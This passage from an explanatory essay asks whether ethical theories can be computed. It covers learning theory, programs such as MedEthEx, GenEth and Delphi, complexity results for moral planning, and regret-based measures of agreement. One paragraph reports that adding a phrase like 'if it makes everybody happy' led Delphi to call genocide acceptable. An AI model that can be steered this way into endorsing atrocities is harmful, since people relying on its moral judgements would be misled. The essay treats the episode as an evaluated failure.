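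McDowell argues that a person's consistency doesn't show that she is following a universal principle, even one she can't state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is doing the same thing as before. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fitted the instruction, so a finite stretch of behaviour never proves that a particular rule is guiding someone. We are right to expect most people to write 1002 after 1000, but according to McDowell this confidence rests on a shared human sense of what counts as going on in the same way. If such a sense is enough for arithmetic, ethical judgments can also be consistent without a universal principle behind them.

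This part of the argument cannot show that moral verdicts are uncomputable, because it applies equally to adding 2, which any computer can do. The claim that every code eventually fails is a stronger objection, but the evidence for it comes from codes that people have drawn up and understood, and most computer programs are very different from such codes.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, a particularist, denies that any consideration must always count the same way, a view philosophers call holism about reasons. W. D. Ross, by contrast, thought that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when other duties outweigh it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny can be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason at all. A receptive audience enables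 the humour to count in favour. If the remark is also offensive, that may cancel the reason, and if the mood is too sombre, the humour may count for more.

Holism does not imply that there are no rules. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, describes someone who judges an act wrong when she learns that it broke a promise, right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when she learns that many more lives were lost as a result. All three judgements fit the rule that breaking a promise is wrong unless it saves more lives than are lost as a result. Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, similarly argue that the conditions that enable or cancel a reason might themselves follow a rule.

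### No short rule, no finite rule, no algorithm

"Morality can't be written as rules" could mean any of three things:

- **No short rule:** no principle that a person could grasp and use gives the right verdict in every case.
- **No finite rule:** no finite set of principles does, however long.
- **No algorithm:** no program gives the right verdict in every case.

A task can have an algorithm even if it has no short rule. Programs can read handwritten postcodes, although nobody can state a rule for which pen strokes make a 7. Many of these programs are neural networks. A network turns its input into numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function, and the last layer gives the answer. Turing's clerk could do all of this with pencil and paper. Someone could print out the weights, but a reader couldn't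 tell from several million numbers which features of a case mattered. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, a 2010 paper on particularism and neural networks, Marcello Guarini calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. A network can compute verdicts even when no surveyable standard gives them.

Whether an algorithm can exist without a finite rule depends on what counts as a rule. Selim Berker argues that particularists are committed to the view that no finite expression captures how reasons combine into a verdict. If programs count as finite expressions, this view rules out an algorithm. But most philosophers expect a principle to explain something. Both sides in the debate agree that a huge list pairing every possible situation with its verdict would not be a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and would not explain why any act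 was wrong. A program could also fail to explain its verdicts and still get them all right.

The implication can also fail in the other direction. "Release her if and only if the software is safe" is a short rule, but no algorithm can apply it to every engineer.

Some opponents of rules welcome the comparison with networks. *Rules*, by the philosopher Paul Churchland, compares moral knowledge to the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master. It argues that no creature could search countless stored rules for the relevant ones in time to act, and looks to neural networks for a better account. Dancy has also suggested that networks might help explain how people learn right from wrong, though Guarini has doubts about this. A particularist who accepts Dancy's suggestion can't also claim that no algorithm could do what a morally competent person does, because a network is an algorithm.

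### How a learner generalises

If a theory has a verdict on every completed hospital form, with its 30 yes-or-no questions, an expert might recognise the right verdict when she sees a form but be unable to state a rule. She labels some forms "permitted" or "forbidden", and these are the training set. The learner chooses a function from forms to verdicts, out of a range of candidates, that agrees with all her labels. It generalises well if this function also gives the right verdicts on forms she hasn't labelled.

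If every possible function is a candidate, the labels provide no information about other forms, because exactly half of the functions that fit the labels permit the act on any new form and half forbid it. Stenseke illustrates the same result with weather forecasts. If every sequence of sunny and rainy days is equally likely, every forecasting method is right half the time on average. Computer scientists call such results no-free-lunch theorems. A learner can generalise only if something other than the labels makes some candidates more eligible than others.

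Suppose, then, that there is a finite number |H| of candidates and that one of them is correct. Let ε be the error rate we can tolerate and δ the risk we accept of exceeding it. In a model of learning that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, it is enough to have

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

labelled cases, drawn at random from the cases the machine will face. To see why, call a candidate bad if its error rate is above ε. The chance that a bad candidate agrees with one random label is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it agrees with n of them is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are no more than |H| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is below |H| × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the formula.

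For example, suppose that an act is permitted exactly when certain questions on the form have certain answers. Each question must be answered yes, must be answered no, or doesn't matter, so there are 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, candidate rules. To be 99% confident of an error rate of at most 5%, the learner needs 752 labelled forms out of more than a billion possible forms. For an error rate of at most 1%, it needs 3,757.

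The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. At a 5% error rate, doubling the number of candidates adds only about 14 labels. If the candidates are all the functions that programs of up to 1,000 bits can compute, about 14,000 labels are enough. A theory without a short rule may therefore take more labels to learn, but it can still be learned. With no restriction on the candidates, there are 2 to the power 2³⁰ of them, and the formula gives about 15 billion labels, more than the number of forms.

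These figures count only the labels, and finding a candidate that fits them can take far more work. The formula also assumes that some candidate fits every label, which may not be true if the expert makes mistakes or several experts disagree. A standard bound for this situation gives about 30,600 forms, instead of 752, to get within five percentage points of the best available candidate. Both bounds give fatal and trivial mistakes equal weight.

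Many learners choose from infinitely many candidates. Suppose a program scores each case for harm and for consent, plots it as a point, and separates permitted from forbidden acts with one of the infinitely many possible straight lines. Lines can separate three points in every possible way, as long as the points aren't in a row, but they can't do this for any set of four. The largest number of points that a learner can label in every possible way is its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The number of training cases needed grows roughly in proportion to it. Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so judging by their VC dimension, we would expect them to generalise badly. They often generalise well in practice, and Stenseke reports that theorists still can't rigorously explain why.

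### Where the restriction comes from

McDowell noticed that pupils can learn morality from remarkably little teaching. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and can then handle new cases. McDowell thinks it would be even more remarkable if the pupil had guessed a universal formula from so little. He thinks the lessons instead refine a sense of similarity that the pupil already shares with the teacher.

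The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge are more favourable to rules, arguing that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless morality had a pattern, with a finite number of considerations and a finite number of conditions that strengthen or cancel them. Critics reply that even wise people judge very unfamiliar cases less reliably than this argument assumes. Learning theory supports only the weaker conclusion that something must restrict the candidates a learner considers. A shared human nature could do this for a pupil, even if nobody could write the restriction down.

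A machine has to get its restriction from somewhere else. Stenseke quotes Karl Popper's remark that the makers of an induction machine must decide in advance which things count as similar. In ethics, that decision is partly moral. For instance, if designers leave a patient's religion out of the input, they have decided that it never matters.

### Four patients and eighteen cases

Anderson and colleagues, who had written Jeremy, also built MedEthEx, a program that learns how to advise a health worker whose patient has refused treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program considers how much harm the refusal would cause (none, some or severe), how much it would reduce the patient's quality of life (not at all, somewhat or significantly), and whether the decision is fully autonomous. This makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. The team trained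 it on four:

| Patient | Right response |
|---|---|
| Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept |
| Refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept |
| Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | Try again |
| Refuses safe surgery on a facial growth that has ruined his social life, probably because of depression | Try again |

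The program learned to recommend trying again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and the refusal would cause any harm or significantly reduce the patient's quality of life. This rule gave the right answer in the other 14 cases too.

Four examples were enough mainly because of the assumption that a stronger reason for a response can never make it less appropriate. For example, if the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, then she should accept every fully autonomous refusal that would do less damage. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to assign the two responses to 18 cases. The four labels alone leave 16,384 of them, and adding the assumption leaves only three. These three differ over patients whose decisions aren't fully autonomous and who risk some or severe harm but no loss in quality of life. For these patients, the program guessed that the worker should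 try again, since no label contradicted this.

MedEthEx's assumption that a consideration always counts in the same direction is plausible for refusals of treatment, but Dancy would deny that it holds everywhere. If the direction can change, a larger amount of a consideration can count against an act that a smaller amount supported. The learner would then need labels for cases whose verdicts MedEthEx could infer under the assumption.

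### A driver who does not brake

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any area in which ethicists agree about particular cases. The program starts with a principle that treats all acts as equally good, then narrows it until it fits every case the ethicists have entered. If two cases are described identically but have different verdicts, the program flags the contradiction, and the ethicists must add a missing feature or use a finer scale.

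One of their examples is a car that can take over from its driver. It scores each act on preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. After four cases, GenEth had learned to prefer one act to another if at least one of these conditions held:

- It is better at staying in lane.
- It is better at preventing a collision.
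- It is at most 1 point worse at staying in lane and at respecting autonomy, and at most 3 points worse at preventing harm.

In another case on Anderson and Anderson's list, someone is standing in front of the car, and the driver can't change lanes and hasn't begun to brake. The ethicists want the car to take control. In their scores, taking control is 2 points worse for autonomy and 2 points better for preventing harm, and the acts are otherwise equal. Taking control therefore meets none of the three conditions. Leaving the driver in control meets the last one, because being 2 points worse at preventing harm is within the limit. The principle learned from four cases would therefore leave the driver in control, and the car would hit the person.

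That principle can also contradict itself. If the car can avoid a collision only by leaving its lane, the principle implies that leaving is better than staying and also that staying is better than leaving. GenEth revises its principle when ethicists enter a case that the principle gets wrong. Because the principle is explicit, they can look for such mistakes before anyone is in danger.

### Jack, Jill and a change of names

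Guarini's 2006 experiment used a small neural network, which has no explicit principle to inspect. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes how Guarini trained it on 22 short cases. For example, Jack killing Jill counted as permissible when innocent lives were saved, but not when Jack made a lot of money. The network then classified 38 further test cases relatively well.

However, the network could become biased towards one sex if the training cases didn't show Jack and Jill doing exactly the same things. A designer could prevent this by replacing the names with "agent" and "victim" before training. That would build in the moral principle that names are irrelevant, which almost everyone accepts, so not all of the network's ethics would come from examples. The network also couldn't give a principle or a reason for its classifications. Guarini considered this a serious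 shortcoming, but a network can match a theory's verdicts without explaining them.

### Whose verdicts the labels record

Later projects used far more examples. In 2020 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. In the utilitarian part, a model had to predict which of two situations was more pleasant. The best model of the time got about 82% of the ordinary test pairs right and 67% of a harder set. The score measures only one part of applying utilitarianism. A model could rank experiences by pleasantness perfectly and still be unable to weigh one person's pain against another's pleasure, or to predict which experiences an act would cause.

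Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million moral judgements. Human raters agreed with about 92% of its answers in the first evaluation. Members of the public soon found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could get Delphi to call even genocide acceptable. In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, the researchers described Delphi as trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States. They reported that it generalised better than off-the-shelf language models but had pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures.

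Delphi's labels recorded what certain people thought, so a perfect learner would have reproduced those people's opinions, including their mistakes. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish between systems that learn from experts and systems that learn from surveys of the public, and they put ETHICS in the second group. Experts' labels have a similar limitation. MedEthEx's answers came from two published authors and the team's own ethicist, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the program can learn only as far as experts agree. If experts agree because they share an ethical theory, the labels may match that theory closely. But experts with different theories can also agree on easy cases, and then the labels don't favour one theory over another.

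Agreement with labels is therefore only a rough measure of agreement with a theory. Suppose a model matches 95% of the labels, and the labels match the theory in 90% of cases. If there are only two possible verdicts, the model matches the theory in between 85% and 95% of cases. The figure is 85% if all its departures from the labels are new errors, and 95% if they all correct errors in the labels.

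It can even be unclear which theory a system is supposed to follow. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues asked two philosophers and a computer scientist to classify 48 machines by ethical theory. After several rounds of discussion, the three still couldn't agree about the systems described in four papers.

Today's language models learn mostly from text that nobody labelled for moral theory, and further training shapes their answers. The Greatest Good Benchmark, which Giovanni Marraffini and colleagues published in 2024, compared the answers of 15 models with utilitarianism. Most models favoured helping everyone impartially, as a utilitarian would, but rejected harming one person to benefit others, which utilitarianism sometimes requires. Their answers matched neither an established theory nor the views of ordinary people. Perhaps a more complicated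 theory would fit them, but someone would have to state that theory independently of the models' answers before agreement with it could count as a success.

### When the wording changes the answer

A more basic problem is that a language model receives only a description of a case. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested several models on moral dilemmas. Unlike the human participants, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so their advice depended on the wording. Such a model might answer "no" both when asked whether a doctor should try again to persuade a patient and when asked whether she should accept the patient's refusal, although these are her only options. The researchers traced the tendency to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Developers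 have since replaced the models in the study, and newer ones may behave differently.

A model like this computes a function from texts to answers, but not from cases to verdicts, because the same case can get two verdicts when it is described in two ways. We can therefore detect some of its errors without knowing the correct verdicts. If a theory's verdict doesn't depend on the wording, a model that gives different verdicts on two descriptions of the same case is wrong at least once. A model that does this for 20% of such pairs is wrong in at least 10% of its answers, whichever such theory we compare it with. Giving the same verdict on both descriptions shows much less, since a program that forbids everything would do that too.

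Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, so even the same text can lead to different verdicts. Designers can turn the randomness off, or ask several times and take the majority verdict. To reduce the effect of wording, they can ask each question in several wordings and pass the case to a person when the verdicts conflict. They can also convert every description into a fixed form, like the hospital's, before the model sees it. The model would then compute a single function from forms to verdicts, but the conversion would have to produce the same form for every description of the same case.

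## How much computation the verdicts need

The robot guard had unlimited time for the engineer's code, but a self-driving ambulance must decide quickly. Even a program that computes exactly the verdict a theory gives is useless if it finishes after the patient has died. Hale's claim is about practical usage, so the number of steps a program takes matters as well as whether it stops.

### How the work grows

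Suppose one program needs n² steps to choose among n acts, and another needs 2ⁿ. At a billion steps per second, the first program would choose among sixty acts in less than four millionths of a second, and the second would take about 37 years. A computer a thousand times faster would cut the second program's time to 13 days, but adding ten more acts would bring it back to about 37 years.

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds a constant times some fixed power of the input's length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the field counts a problem as feasible if a polynomial-time program can solve it. A program takes exponential time if its number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, where n is the input's length. Stenseke explains that most computer scientists accept that any two reasonable kinds of computer differ in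 speed by at most a polynomial, so the classification hardly depends on the hardware.

Three classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- **P** contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers a program can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

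For example, a relief agency with £1 million wants to know whether it can save at least 1,000 lives by funding some of 30 projects. The agency can check any proposed list of projects by adding up the costs and the lives saved. Finding a suitable list by trial and error could mean checking more than a billion lists. The problem is in NP, and nobody knows whether it is in P.

Every problem in P is also in NP. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try all possible pieces of evidence one after another, reusing the same memory. Most computer scientists believe that the three classes differ. But whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026, and nobody had proved that P differs from PSPACE either.

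A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. The relief agency's problem is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard, and probably harder.

### From single acts to plans

Stenseke starts with the easiest case for a consequentialist, in which an oracle reveals the value of any act's outcome in a single step. The program queries the oracle about each act in turn and stores the best so far. This takes 3 + 5n steps for n acts, so the time grows linearly with the number of acts. If the oracle reports several values separately, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the number of queries is the number of acts times the number of values.

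People often do more than one thing, though, and the value of a combination of acts may differ from the sum of their separate values. Two drugs might each help a patient but be dangerous together. With four possible treatments, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations to ask about. Order can matter too, since an anaesthetic helps only if it comes before the operation. Four acts allow 4 sequences of one act, 12 of two, 24 of three and 24 of all four, for a total of 64. Ten acts allow 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 sequences. Twenty allow about a million combinations and 6.6 billion billion sequences, and asking about every sequence would take about 210 years at a billion questions per second.

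If an oracle supplies the value of each combination and its answers follow no pattern, a program must query every combination to be sure of finding the best one, because any it hasn't checked might be better. This holds whether or not P equals NP. P versus NP matters when a short formula determines the values, because a program could then analyze the formula instead of trying every combination.

### Unknown causes and hidden facts

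Real machines have no oracle, so they have to predict what their acts will cause. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Stenseke draws one for a runaway trolley, with eight yes-or-no variables that include whether it is raining, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. A full table of probabilities would need 2⁸ = 256 rows, while the network needs only a few numbers for each variable.

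Prediction is easy if the causes form a chain. The program works out the probability of each variable from the one before it. With n variables that can each take v values, this takes about n × v² steps. But causes can also combine in complicated ways. Suppose a treatment harms a patient only if a hundred conditions all hold, and each condition involves three of the patient's thirty unknown genes, such as "gene 4 is active, or gene 9 is not, or gene 17 is". If each gene has an independent 50% chance of being active, the probability of harm is above zero exactly when some pattern of genes meets all hundred conditions. Deciding whether such a pattern exists is the satisfiability problem, which in 1971 became the first problem proved NP-complete. Calculating probabilities in an arbitrary network is therefore NP-hard. Estimating them to within 50% of the true value is also NP-hard, because the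 estimate must be exactly zero whenever the true value is zero.

The task becomes harder still when the machine acts repeatedly and can't see everything that matters. Suppose a care robot listens outside a patient's door. Each minute it either waits or calls a nurse, then hears a noise or silence. A plan has to specify its first act, an act for each of the two things it might hear, an act for each of the four possible sequences after that, and so on. A five-minute plan has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 choices, so there are 2³¹ plans, about two billion. For ten minutes, the number of plans has 308 digits. Programs can skip many of these plans, but deciding how well the best plan can do is PSPACE-complete when the number of rounds is no larger than the number of states the world can be in.

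If the decisions go on forever, the problem becomes undecidable. Stenseke cites a proof by Omid Madani and colleagues that no algorithm can find the best plan for every partly observed problem with an endless future. If the rewards have a fixed limit and future rewards are discounted, a program can still find a plan that is nearly the best.

Another of Stenseke's examples is a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. Unwatched children may get into mischief, so the manager has to decide at each moment which ones to watch. Mathematicians call this a restless bandit problem. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, even if the children behave predictably. Deciding whether any policy can achieve a reward above zero is also PSPACE-hard, so a fast method that guarantees a result within some percentage of the best is very unlikely to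 exist.

### Are perfect moral machines impossible?

Stenseke "firmly" concludes that no machine can live up to consequentialism, theories of duty or virtue ethics. He treats a perfect moral machine as one that exactly solves every problem its theory poses. For consequentialism, these include the planning and prediction problems above. Theories of duty face similar problems if their rules must account for what other people will do and expect. A machine must then predict people who are also predicting the machine. If it considers four models of another person at each of four levels, it has 4⁴ = 256 partly observed planning problems to solve. Virtue ethics requires learning from experience, and finding a rule that fits a set of examples can be NP-hard. Stenseke draws his conclusion because some of these problems are undecidable and many of the others have no fast algorithm if P and NP differ.

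The argument also assumes the extended Church-Turing thesis, which holds that no physical computer is more than polynomially faster than a Turing machine. One sentence in the article describes the thesis as false, but the argument works only if it is true. Quantum computers may be an exception for some problems, but nobody has found a way for them to solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

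"Impossible" is accurate for the undecidable problems, provided that the theory has a verdict on each of them. It is too strong for the others, because a slow machine could still get every answer right, although no machine could always be both exact and fast. Hale had already given up exact equivalence, so he could accept all of Stenseke's results. But Stenseke considers mainly exact solutions because anyone who accepts inexact ones has to justify how much inexactness is acceptable, and Hale needs to provide that justification.

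Stenseke also proposes that a moral theory, insofar as it is meant to guide its followers, should pose only problems they have the resources to solve. Bales distinguishes a decision procedure from an account of which acts are right. A theory that poses intractable problems makes a poor decision procedure, but it could still be the correct account.

### Two results about duty

Research seems to conflict on whether duties are easier to compute than consequences, as many writers on machine ethics have assumed. In *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, Reynolds (2005) defined a condition that an act must satisfy under each of several theories and analysed how long it takes to meet it. Reynolds found that consequentialism and deontology, the family of theories based on duties, were equally complex and that hedonism was simpler. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency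 of Ethical Algorithms*, report that in Reynolds's analysis consequentialism and deontology both need exponential time in the worst case.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, found a large difference instead, and published a journal version in 2020. They studied a program that receives a finished plan and has to judge whether it is permissible. The input describes the starting situation, what each act does, and any events that will happen by themselves, such as a trolley moving forward. It also gives a number for the moral value of each act and each fact. The program then applies one of six principles:

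| Principle | What the program must rule out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | An act in the plan with a negative value | Linear time |
| Do no harm | A harm that skipping some of the acts would have avoided | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | A harm that helped to achieve the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | A bad act, a bad goal, harm as a means, or no overall benefit | co-NP-complete |
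| Asimov's first law | A harm that some other plan would have avoided | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | A reachable situation with a higher total value | PSPACE-complete |

The class co-NP is the counterpart of NP for problems whose "no" answers are quick to check. For instance, someone can show that a plan breaks the do-no-harm principle just by pointing out which acts the agent should have skipped. Confirming that a plan of 30 acts is harmless, however, could require checking more than a billion sets of acts.

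The proof for utilitarianism turns a puzzle into a moral choice. Suppose a rescue robot can reach one survivor immediately. A second survivor lies behind heavy blocks of rubble, and the robot can reach her only by sliding the blocks into a certain arrangement. Each rescue is worth 1 and nothing else has value. A plan that rescues only the first survivor is permissible if and only if no sequence of moves produces that arrangement. The same construction works for any puzzle of this kind, and deciding whether such puzzles have a solution is PSPACE-complete. Judging plans by utilitarianism is therefore at least as hard.

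The duty check is easy to compute because someone has already assigned each act a moral value. In their model of the footbridge case, where an agent can stop a trolley by pushing a large man in front of it, Lindner and colleagues give the push a value of −1. The program reads this number and forbids the plan. It would permit the plan if they had entered 0. They deliberately allow an act to have a good value even if all its effects are bad.

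This explains how the two papers can both be right. When the values of the acts are part of the input, the program only has to read down a list. If the program has to work out for itself whether an act satisfies a duty, it may have to search through effects and alternatives just as a utilitarian does, and we would expect the two theories to be equally complex to apply, as in Reynolds's analysis. Even the table doesn't show that rules need little computation in general. Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm, is as hard to apply as utilitarianism in this model.

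Lindner and colleagues also consider only how hard it is to judge a plan, not to find one. A robot that follows duties can rule out the forbidden acts, but it still has to combine the remaining acts into a plan that achieves its goal. This is the ordinary planning problem, which is also PSPACE-complete.

### Do rules save work?

Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much time a rule can save. They created simulated environments with ten situations, each with several possible acts, and gave every act a random whole-number value from −40 to 40. The programs had no access to an act's value until they had tried it. Each program made 300 decisions, and the researchers counted the steps it took.

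The first program tried every act in a situation. Each time the situation came up again, it compared all the results and chose the best act. The second repeated any act that had turned out to have a positive value. The third worked like the first until it found the best act, then stored a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y". All three levelled off after about 100 decisions. The second program was much faster than the first but chose acts that were merely good enough. The third did as well as the first with a twentieth of the resources.

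The rules save computation only because the same ten situations keep recurring. Suppose it takes 1,000 steps to find the best act and 10 steps to look up a rule. Over 100 identical cases, a program with rules takes about 2,000 steps and a program without them takes 100,000. If every case is new, the rules never apply, and looking for them adds 10 steps to each decision. The experiment also labeled each situation, so the program didn't have to identify it. In a real ambulance, the program would have to identify the situation from camera images and radio messages before it could apply a rule.

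Learning the rules can also require performing harmful acts. The programs learned that an act was worth −40 by performing it, which would be unacceptable if the act killed someone. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this kind of exploration only when no act could be devastating.

Stenseke's analysis of the Golden Rule shows that a verdict can require little computation but a lot of information. Suppose a machine has 10 possible acts and 20 preferences of its own, and treats others only in ways it would accept being treated itself. Comparing each act with each preference takes at most 10 × 20 = 200 checks. This version of the rule has absurd results, since a judge who doesn't want to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the machine instead considers the preferences of 1,000 other people, with 20 preferences each, it needs 200,000 checks, which still take a fraction of a second. But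 someone must first find out those 20,000 preferences and how each act would affect them.

Legal rules can look simple for a similar reason. Most people have little trouble obeying the law, but lawyers and judges work hard to settle what it means in difficult cases. "Do not harm others" is also much easier to apply in some settings than in others. For a self-driving car it mostly means avoiding collisions, but a robot in a classroom could hurt a child in ways that nobody has listed.

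Some evidence suggests that rules save people effort. In a 2008 experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues, an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements. This is evidence about how people reach these judgements, and the non-utilitarian ones may rely on years of upbringing that the experiment didn't time.

### When thinking changes the right act

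If a calculation is slow, its answer can become wrong before it finishes. Suppose an ambulance can take a patient to a specialist centre or to the nearest hospital. If it leaves immediately, her chance of survival is 90% at the centre and 80% at the hospital. Each minute of delay lowers her chance by 4 points at the centre, because the journey is longer, and by 1 point at the hospital. After t minutes the chances are 90 − 4t and 80 − t, so the hospital becomes the better choice after three minutes and twenty seconds.

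A program that takes five minutes to analyse the original description will choose the centre. That was the right verdict when the program started, but by the time it finishes, the patient has a 70% chance at the centre and a 75% chance at the hospital. Leaving immediately for either one would have been better than waiting for the analysis.

The same act can therefore be right at one time and wrong at another. Holly Smith's *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* examines what moral principles would have to be like if the truth of a moral statement can change over time. Smith also argues that people should take their own moral limitations into account, and sometimes choose a lesser act over a better one. It seems reasonable to treat a machine's slowness in the same way. If the machine can't finish the ideal calculation in time, its best available procedure may be a cruder one.

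To compare a machine's verdict with a theory's, we also need to specify when the agent will act. The ambulance's program should evaluate the choice as it will be when the program finishes, so it must predict its own running time. Its designers can avoid this difficulty by setting a deadline. If the program always answers after exactly one minute, it can compare 86% with 79% and correctly choose the centre.

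The right deadline depends on how much further analysis is likely to improve the decision. Suppose another minute of analysis has a 30% chance of revealing an option that is 10 points better, but the delay loses 2 points. The expected gain is 3 points, so the minute is worthwhile. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected gain is only 1 point, which is less than the loss from delay, and the program should stop. A program that had to calculate whether each calculation was worth making would face the regress that Bales's opponents described. Designers can prevent this by estimating the gains and losses in advance, when no patient is waiting.

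### Small and structured cases

A problem is NP-hard or PSPACE-hard because of its most difficult cases, which a machine may never encounter. With four possible acts, even a program that considers every order has only 64 plans to compare. A polynomial-time program can also be impractical. One that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would need about 10³⁰ steps for only two acts, whereas a program that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about a million for twenty.

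Large cases can be easy to compute when few of the acts interact. If the values of acts add up, a utilitarian can perform every act with a positive value and leave out the rest, without comparing any combinations. If 30 treatments fall into ten groups of three, and treatments interact only within their own group, the program can find the best choice for each group separately. Each group has 2³ = 8 possible choices, including no treatment, so the program needs 80 evaluations instead of more than a billion. The work grows in proportion to the number of groups, but exponentially with the size of each group.

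The relief agency's problem is NP-complete, yet its own case is easy to solve exactly. Suppose every project costs a whole number of thousands of pounds. Let B(j, m) be the most lives the agency can save with m thousand pounds if it considers only the first j projects. For each new project, the agency either leaves it out or pays its cost c and saves a further s lives, so

B(j, m) = the larger of B(j − 1, m) and B(j − 1, m − c) + s.

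If the project costs more than m, the agency can only skip it. With no projects, the agency saves nobody, so a program can start from zero and fill in a table with 30 rows and 1,001 columns. After about 30,000 simple steps, the last entry gives the most lives the agency can save with its £1 million. The method becomes slow only if the costs are very large numbers with no larger common unit, for example if the agency had a budget of trillions and counted every penny.

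These shortcuts are exact only if the real problem has the structure the program assumes. Stenseke similarly points out that a simplified Bayesian network is quick to use but may leave out a real cause. If two treatments in different groups interact, the program with 80 evaluations will still finish almost instantly, but it may prescribe both.

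## How close is close enough

Hale says that computable procedures can be "largely" equivalent to an ethical theory, and that some are "sufficiently" equivalent for practical usage. "Largely" concerns how often the verdicts match. "Sufficiently" also depends on how serious the mismatches are and what the machine is for, so a procedure could meet either description without meeting the other.

### Three measures of agreement

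Take a procedure that makes N decisions, judged by a theory that gives every act a utility. The regret of a decision is the utility of the best available act minus the utility of the act chosen. There are then at least three ways to measure how well the procedure agrees with the theory:

- **Share of agreement:** the fraction of the N decisions in which the procedure chose an act that the theory permits.
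- **Worst disagreement:** the largest regret in any single decision.
- **Total regret:** the sum of the regrets over all N decisions.

Imagine two hospital programs that each make a million decisions and agree with the theory 99.9% of the time, so each makes 1,000 errors. One errs only when two treatments are nearly tied, and each error lowers a patient's chance of survival by one percentage point, or 0.01 expected lives. The other loses a whole life with each error. The share of agreement is the same, but one program loses 10 lives and the other loses 1,000. The table adds two more programs:

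| Program | Errors | Share of agreement | Worst disagreement | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs near ties | 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.01 lives | 10 lives |
| Loses a life per error | 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 life | 1,000 lives |
| Makes many tiny errors | 200,000 | 80% | 0.00001 lives | 2 lives |
| Makes one disastrous error | 1 | 99.9999% | 5,000 lives | 5,000 lives |

The program that matches the theory's verdicts most often does the most damage, and the one that matches them least often does the least. A high rate of agreement can also be trivial. If the theory forbids only one in 1,000 of the acts evaluated, a program that permits all of them gives the right verdict 99.9% of the time but misses every wrong act.

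The three measures are related, because total regret can't exceed the number of errors multiplied by the worst disagreement. If a designer can guarantee at most 1,000 errors, none worse than 0.01 lives, the total is at most 10 lives. But the total doesn't show how the losses are distributed. All 1,000 errors might affect patients with the same rare disease, which would matter a great deal to anyone who cares about fairness as well as the number of deaths.

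One could also compare the machine's utilities with the theory's, rather than their verdicts. If the two sets of numbers never differ by more than d, the machine's choice is at most 2d worse than the best one, because the machine can overrate its choice by d and underrate the best act by d. But a large difference doesn't show that the choices are bad, since multiplying every utility by ten changes none of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore requires a distance that gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret. Two utility functions would then be close exactly when the worst-case regret is low. Their distance would be zero exactly when they rank all policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the same order. *STARC* (2023) proves that an earlier distance, called EPIC, limits a type of regret that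 rarely matters in practice and gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the type that does.

### Errors about absolute duties

In utilitarianism, the quantity that makes an act right also measures how far another act falls short. A theory of absolute duties has no such quantity. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) represents duties by assigning a value of minus infinity to any plan that breaks a rule. If we measured regret on that scale, breaking one promise would be as large an error as committing a thousand murders.

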